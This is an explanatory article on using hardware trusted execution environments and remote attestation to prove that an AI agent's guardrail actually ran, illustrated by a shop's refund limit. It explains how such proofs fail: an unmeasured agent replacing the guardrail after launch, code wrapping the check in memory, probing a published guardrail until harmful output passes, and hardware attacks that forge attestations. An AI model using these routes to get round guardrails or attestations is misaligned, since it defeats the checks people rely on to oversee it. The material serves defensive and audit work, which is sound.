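The shop can test its refund service and read its logs, but an outsider can't. Suppose the payment provider charges lower fees if the shop applies a 500-dollar limit to every refund its agent requests. Even if the shop publishes the refund service's source code and promises to run it, the provider can't tell whether the server runs that code, an edited copy or no check at all.

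Remote attestation can give the provider some evidence of which code a remote machine loaded, in the form of a signed statement backed by hardware or a cloud platform. The machine needs a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area designed so that the machine's other software can't read or change what runs inside. Early TEEs protected a single program and had little memory. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

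### From source code to a signed answer

If the refund service ran in a TEE, a refund of 400 dollars would go through these steps:

1. The shop publishes the service's source code and build instructions.
2. The server loads the finished program into the TEE.
3. The platform hashes everything it loads. The result is the measurement, m.
4. The program runs. It receives a request x, here 40,000 cents for a certain order, and produces a response r, here an instruction to pay.
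5. The program computes d = Hash(x, r), which commits it to this request and this response.
6. The platform signs a document containing m and d with a key that the shop can't read.
7. The payment provider checks the document before it pays.

The request should also contain a nonce, a random number that the provider has just chosen. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, explains that the nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old attestation. The provider then makes four checks:

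| The provider compares | A mismatch means |
|---|---|
| The signature with the platform maker's certificate | Someone forged or altered the document |
| m with the value it computed from the public source | The server loaded a different program |
| d with the hash of the request and response | Someone changed one of them |
| The nonce with the one it sent | The document is old |

The comparison of m is useful only if the service has a reproducible build.

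Unlike a hash of `check_action`, this measurement includes the libraries and operating system in the loaded image, so a different parser version would change m. The platform also computes it outside the program, where a malicious library in the process can't interfere.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a developer who claims to run a guardrail but may have skipped or altered it. The agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls all pass through a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail and its settings. The platform measures the wrapper when it loads, before the developer adds the private agent, so users can identify the guardrail without seeing the developer's prompts.

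The researchers built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and send messages for its owner. They ran it on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated environments for cloud customers, and tried two guardrails, Llama Guard 3 and Loki. Loki picks out the factual claims in an answer and checks them by searching the web.

They then simulated three kinds of tampering:

| Change | What revealed it | Detected |
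|---|---|---|
| One line of the guardrail's code | m differed | 10 of 10 |
| One byte of the attestation | The signature was invalid | 100 of 100 |
| The response shown to the user | d differed | 100 of 100 |

A sound hash or signature should catch every change of this kind, so the perfect scores mainly confirm that the researchers connected the parts correctly. None of the three tests changed the guardrail in memory after it had loaded.

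The protected version was between 25 and 38 per cent slower:

| Task | Without the TEE | With the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Answer to a message in the same test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Answer to a factual question | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

Producing an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. A message that needs one answer and one Llama Guard check would take about 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5. The percentages are rough because the times varied a lot between messages.

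The price difference was larger. The server with the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that can run OpenClaw. Over a 30-day month, that is about $138, compared with $7.50. Jin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to memory, because the enclave has to hold its whole operating system and all its libraries in memory. A company that already rents a larger server would pay a smaller premium.

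### Which parts the measurement leaves out

| Part of the tested system | Covered by m? |
|---|---|
| The guardrail's code and settings | Yes |
| Libraries and operating system in the image | Yes |
| The code that calls outside services | Yes |
| The developer's agent | No, because it loads later |
| The weights of Llama Guard 3 | No, because an outside service ran the model |
| GPT-5.1, the model behind the agent | No, for the same reason |

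The unmeasured agent is the more serious gap. If it can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to replace the guardrail after the platform has computed m. Jin and colleagues warn that the wrapper must not allow this, and suggest accepting only prompts and other text that can't run as code. That restriction would suit a simple chatbot, but an agent's own Python tools would have to be included in the public image, isolated from the guardrail, or run on another machine.

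The guardrail accessed Llama Guard through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models. The measured code can confirm that it has reached the genuine service, but not which weights produced the verdict. This is a common problem with hosted models that can change while their address stays the same. The refund service avoids this problem because its limit is written in its source code. If it fetched the limit from a configuration server instead, m would stay the same even if someone mistakenly entered 5000 instead of 500.

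The commitment d can also be incomplete. When the researchers put the agent on Telegram, they included the response in d but not the user's question. A user could verify that the answer "No" came from the measured program, but not which question it answered. In the refund example, an approval that didn't name the order could be used for a different order.

### Why the measurement can stay valid after a change

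The platform takes the measurement when it launches the program, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes. It doesn't keep hashing the program's memory afterwards. Suppose the shop puts its old refund check and the faulty tracer into one image:

1. At 9:00 the platform loads the image and computes m.
2. At 9:01 the program starts, and the tracer wraps `check_action`.
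3. At 9:05 a customer asks for 900 dollars. The wrapper drops the exception, and the program approves the refund.
4. The platform signs the value of m from 9:00 together with a correct d for the approval.

All four of the provider's checks succeed, although the limit had no effect. The attestation is accurate, because the server did load that image and the program did give that answer. The provider could have found the tracer by reading everything in the image, but not if the program had downloaded the tracer after starting. A new attestation wouldn't help in either case, because the platform would sign the same m again.

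The shop can narrow this gap by limiting what can happen after launch. The image could follow the refund service's rules on libraries and files, and also leave out the command shell and any way to install packages. Unless the image's code has a flaw, only code covered by m could then alter the guardrail in memory, and the provider could read all of that code. Reference monitors are kept small for the same reason.

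Some files have to load later, such as a classifier's weights when they are too large for the image. The measured program can hash these files before using them and stop if a hash is wrong. Since the expected hashes are part of the program, m covers them too. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) similarly check a model's weights against a published hash. They also start a fresh enclave with empty memory for each user session. This removes changes left over from earlier sessions, but it wouldn't remove the tracer, which wraps the check again at every start.

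Another approach, control-flow attestation, records the path a program takes through its code so that an outsider can compare it with the permitted paths. In the example, the record would show that the program paid the refund after the check had rejected it. Researchers have worked on this method for years, mostly for small devices. *WarpGuard* (2026) is an attempt to extend it to programs that divide their work between a processor and a graphics chip (GPU), as AI systems do. For now, the provider would learn more by sending a forbidden test refund through the attested service.

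A clean image and a recorded path don't rule out an agent following a malicious instruction hidden in a document, because the attack changes only the text the agent reads and not its code. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that a TEE will faithfully run an agent whose reasoning has been hijacked in this way.

### A guardrail can run and still fail

The same tests show how much harm an attested guardrail can let through. On unsafe messages, Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 0.59, the share of its warnings that were right, and a recall of 0.54, the share of unsafe messages it caught. The F1 score combines the two:

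> F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 ÷ (0.59 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56

Out of 100 unsafe messages, this guardrail would catch 54 and miss 46. It would also raise about 38 false alarms. Each of the 46 missed messages could come with a valid proof that the guardrail had run. Loki did somewhat better, with an F1 score of 0.76 on false claims.

Publishing the guardrail also helps a dishonest developer, who can privately test harmful answers against it until one gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads users this way while showing them a genuine proof. They insist that nobody should advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. They advise demanding proof of a guardrail that experts regard as best practice, but the experts would first have to agree on one.

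A proof is more useful for a simple rule than for a classifier. If the provider knows that the refund service's few lines of code ran as written, it can work out which refunds the code allows. An outsider learns much less from knowing that a classifier ran, because nobody can predict its verdicts from its code.

### Attesting a test result

Attestable audits address part of this problem by attaching a test score to the model. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the model's owner and the auditor don't have to show each other their files:

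1. If the model is too large for the TEE, the owner has a TEE make a smaller version. The TEE publishes an attestation linking the hashes of the two versions.
2. The owner sends the encrypted model to a TEE, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. The TEE runs the test and publishes the score with the hashes of the model, program and questions.
3. Another TEE loads the model for users, after checking its hash against the audited one. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the model, its score, the user's prompt and the response.

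The researchers tried this on Nitro Enclaves with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta. It answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on a GPU. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 on the GPU.

The paper says the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as using a GPU, but its own price table points to a higher figure:

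| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Compared with the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on ordinary processors | 5.80 dollars | 48 times |
| Ordinary processors without an enclave | 2.61 dollars | 22 times |
| GPU without a TEE | 0.12 dollars | 1 |

The 21.7 figure thus seems to cover only the slow processors, and adding the enclave roughly doubles the overhead. The researchers expect a finished system to have about a fivefold overhead on GPUs that support TEEs.

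The same method could work for a guardrail's classifier. A user would learn that this exact classifier had run and had caught 54 per cent of the unsafe messages in a named test. An audit takes time, and the owner has to repeat it for each new version, whereas Jin and colleagues' method lets a developer switch to another published guardrail without a new audit. The score also covers only the test's questions, so it could mislead users about how well the classifier handles messages from the shop's real customers.

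### Confidential AI services in use

Several companies already use TEEs for AI, mainly to keep users' messages private. One Microsoft Azure service runs a language model inside an Intel TDX virtual machine. According to Bicakci, the service's public attestation policy lists the approved versions of the model, the supporting software and the system prompt. Such a policy could also list a guardrail. Apple's Private Cloud Compute lets outsiders inspect the software it runs, and Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference.

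The hardware has improved since the prototypes. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues noted that TEEs couldn't yet span several GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* explains that TEEs on Blackwell chips now can, because these chips encrypt the connections between GPUs. *C8s* (2026) describes a system for clusters of machines that combines the attestations of each machine's processor and GPUs into one report. A developer could therefore run Llama Guard next to the rest of the guardrail and check its weights, instead of calling an outside service.

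Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp has had trouble with the connection between the user and the TEE. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could redirect a user's encrypted data to another machine while the user verified a genuine server. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw mainly threatens privacy. If each response has its own signed d, as in Proof-of-Guardrail, the other machine can read the request but shouldn't be able to sign its own answer.

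### Attacks on the hardware

All of this depends on the TEE, and researchers have broken TEEs repeatedly since 2025:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access and a device costing under 50 euros | Reads protected data |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Physical access and equipment costing under 1,000 dollars | Forges Intel attestations |
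| StackWarp (January 2026) | Control of the host server | Changes what a running program does on AMD chips |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Control of the host server's firmware | Reads and changes protected memory and forges AMD attestations |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Control of the server, brief physical access and a device costing under 200 dollars | Forges Intel attestations, with more limited effects on AMD |

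In the three physical attacks, a small device sits between the processor and its memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) attributes both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to one weakness in the chips, which always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. KU Leuven, the university that developed Battering RAM, says the attack exposes a flaw in the hardware design that earlier software fixes did not remove.

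Forged attestations are the most serious result for guardrails, because they let a server claim any measurement. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that had Intel's highest trust status. They could then sign attestations for programs running without any protection. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own. A developer who forged attestations this way could show users the correct m for a guardrail that wasn't running.

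The DDRop attack discards changes on their way to memory, so the processor uses old data. The chips can detect whether memory is encrypted, but not whether it is current (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026, *DDRop*). If the refund service lowered its limit from $800 to $500, such an attack could in principle leave the old limit in force.

StackWarp and Fabricked need no physical access, and both can defeat a guardrail after a correct measurement. StackWarp can redirect a program that is already running, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). Researchers used Fabricked to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode after attestation, which let the host decrypt its memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

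AMD released updates for both flaws. An attestation normally also covers the platform's firmware, so an outside verifier can refuse versions with known flaws.

The physical attacks have no such remedy. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't repair the memory encryption with an update. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that attacks with these devices are out of scope, meaning it never promised protection against them. Intel and AMD gave the same answer about DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

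The vendors' position is reasonable for a large data centre, where guards and access controls make it hard to attach a device to a server. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes the resulting arrangement, in which customers don't have to trust the cloud company's software but must trust the company not to tamper with its own machines. The vendors' position is much less reasonable when the suspect owns the server, as a dishonest guardrail developer might.

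The provider therefore needs to know where the machine is, and an ordinary attestation may not show it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, which uses TEEs, compares the large clouds. On Google Cloud, an Intel attestation identifies the chip and the software but doesn't prove that the machine is in a Google building. Azure's attestation shows that the machine belongs to Azure, but outsiders can't match part of Microsoft's software to its published source. Only AWS can sign a Nitro attestation, so the location is clear, but Nitro doesn't protect against an AWS insider with physical access. Intel has designed a way for operators to vouch for particular machines, but the tools weren't available when the post appeared.

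Mathematical proofs that a computation ran correctly would remove the need to trust hardware. But Bicakci considers them far too slow for today's large language models, so they aren't yet an option for most classifiers.

To verify the refund limit, the payment provider could accept attestations from AWS but refuse those from a server in the shop's own office. The shop would profit from a fake limit, and on its own server it could fake one by attaching a device that costs less than 1,000 dollars. At AWS, it would need help from an employee with access to the signing system or the machines, which seems very unlikely for a few 900-dollar refunds.
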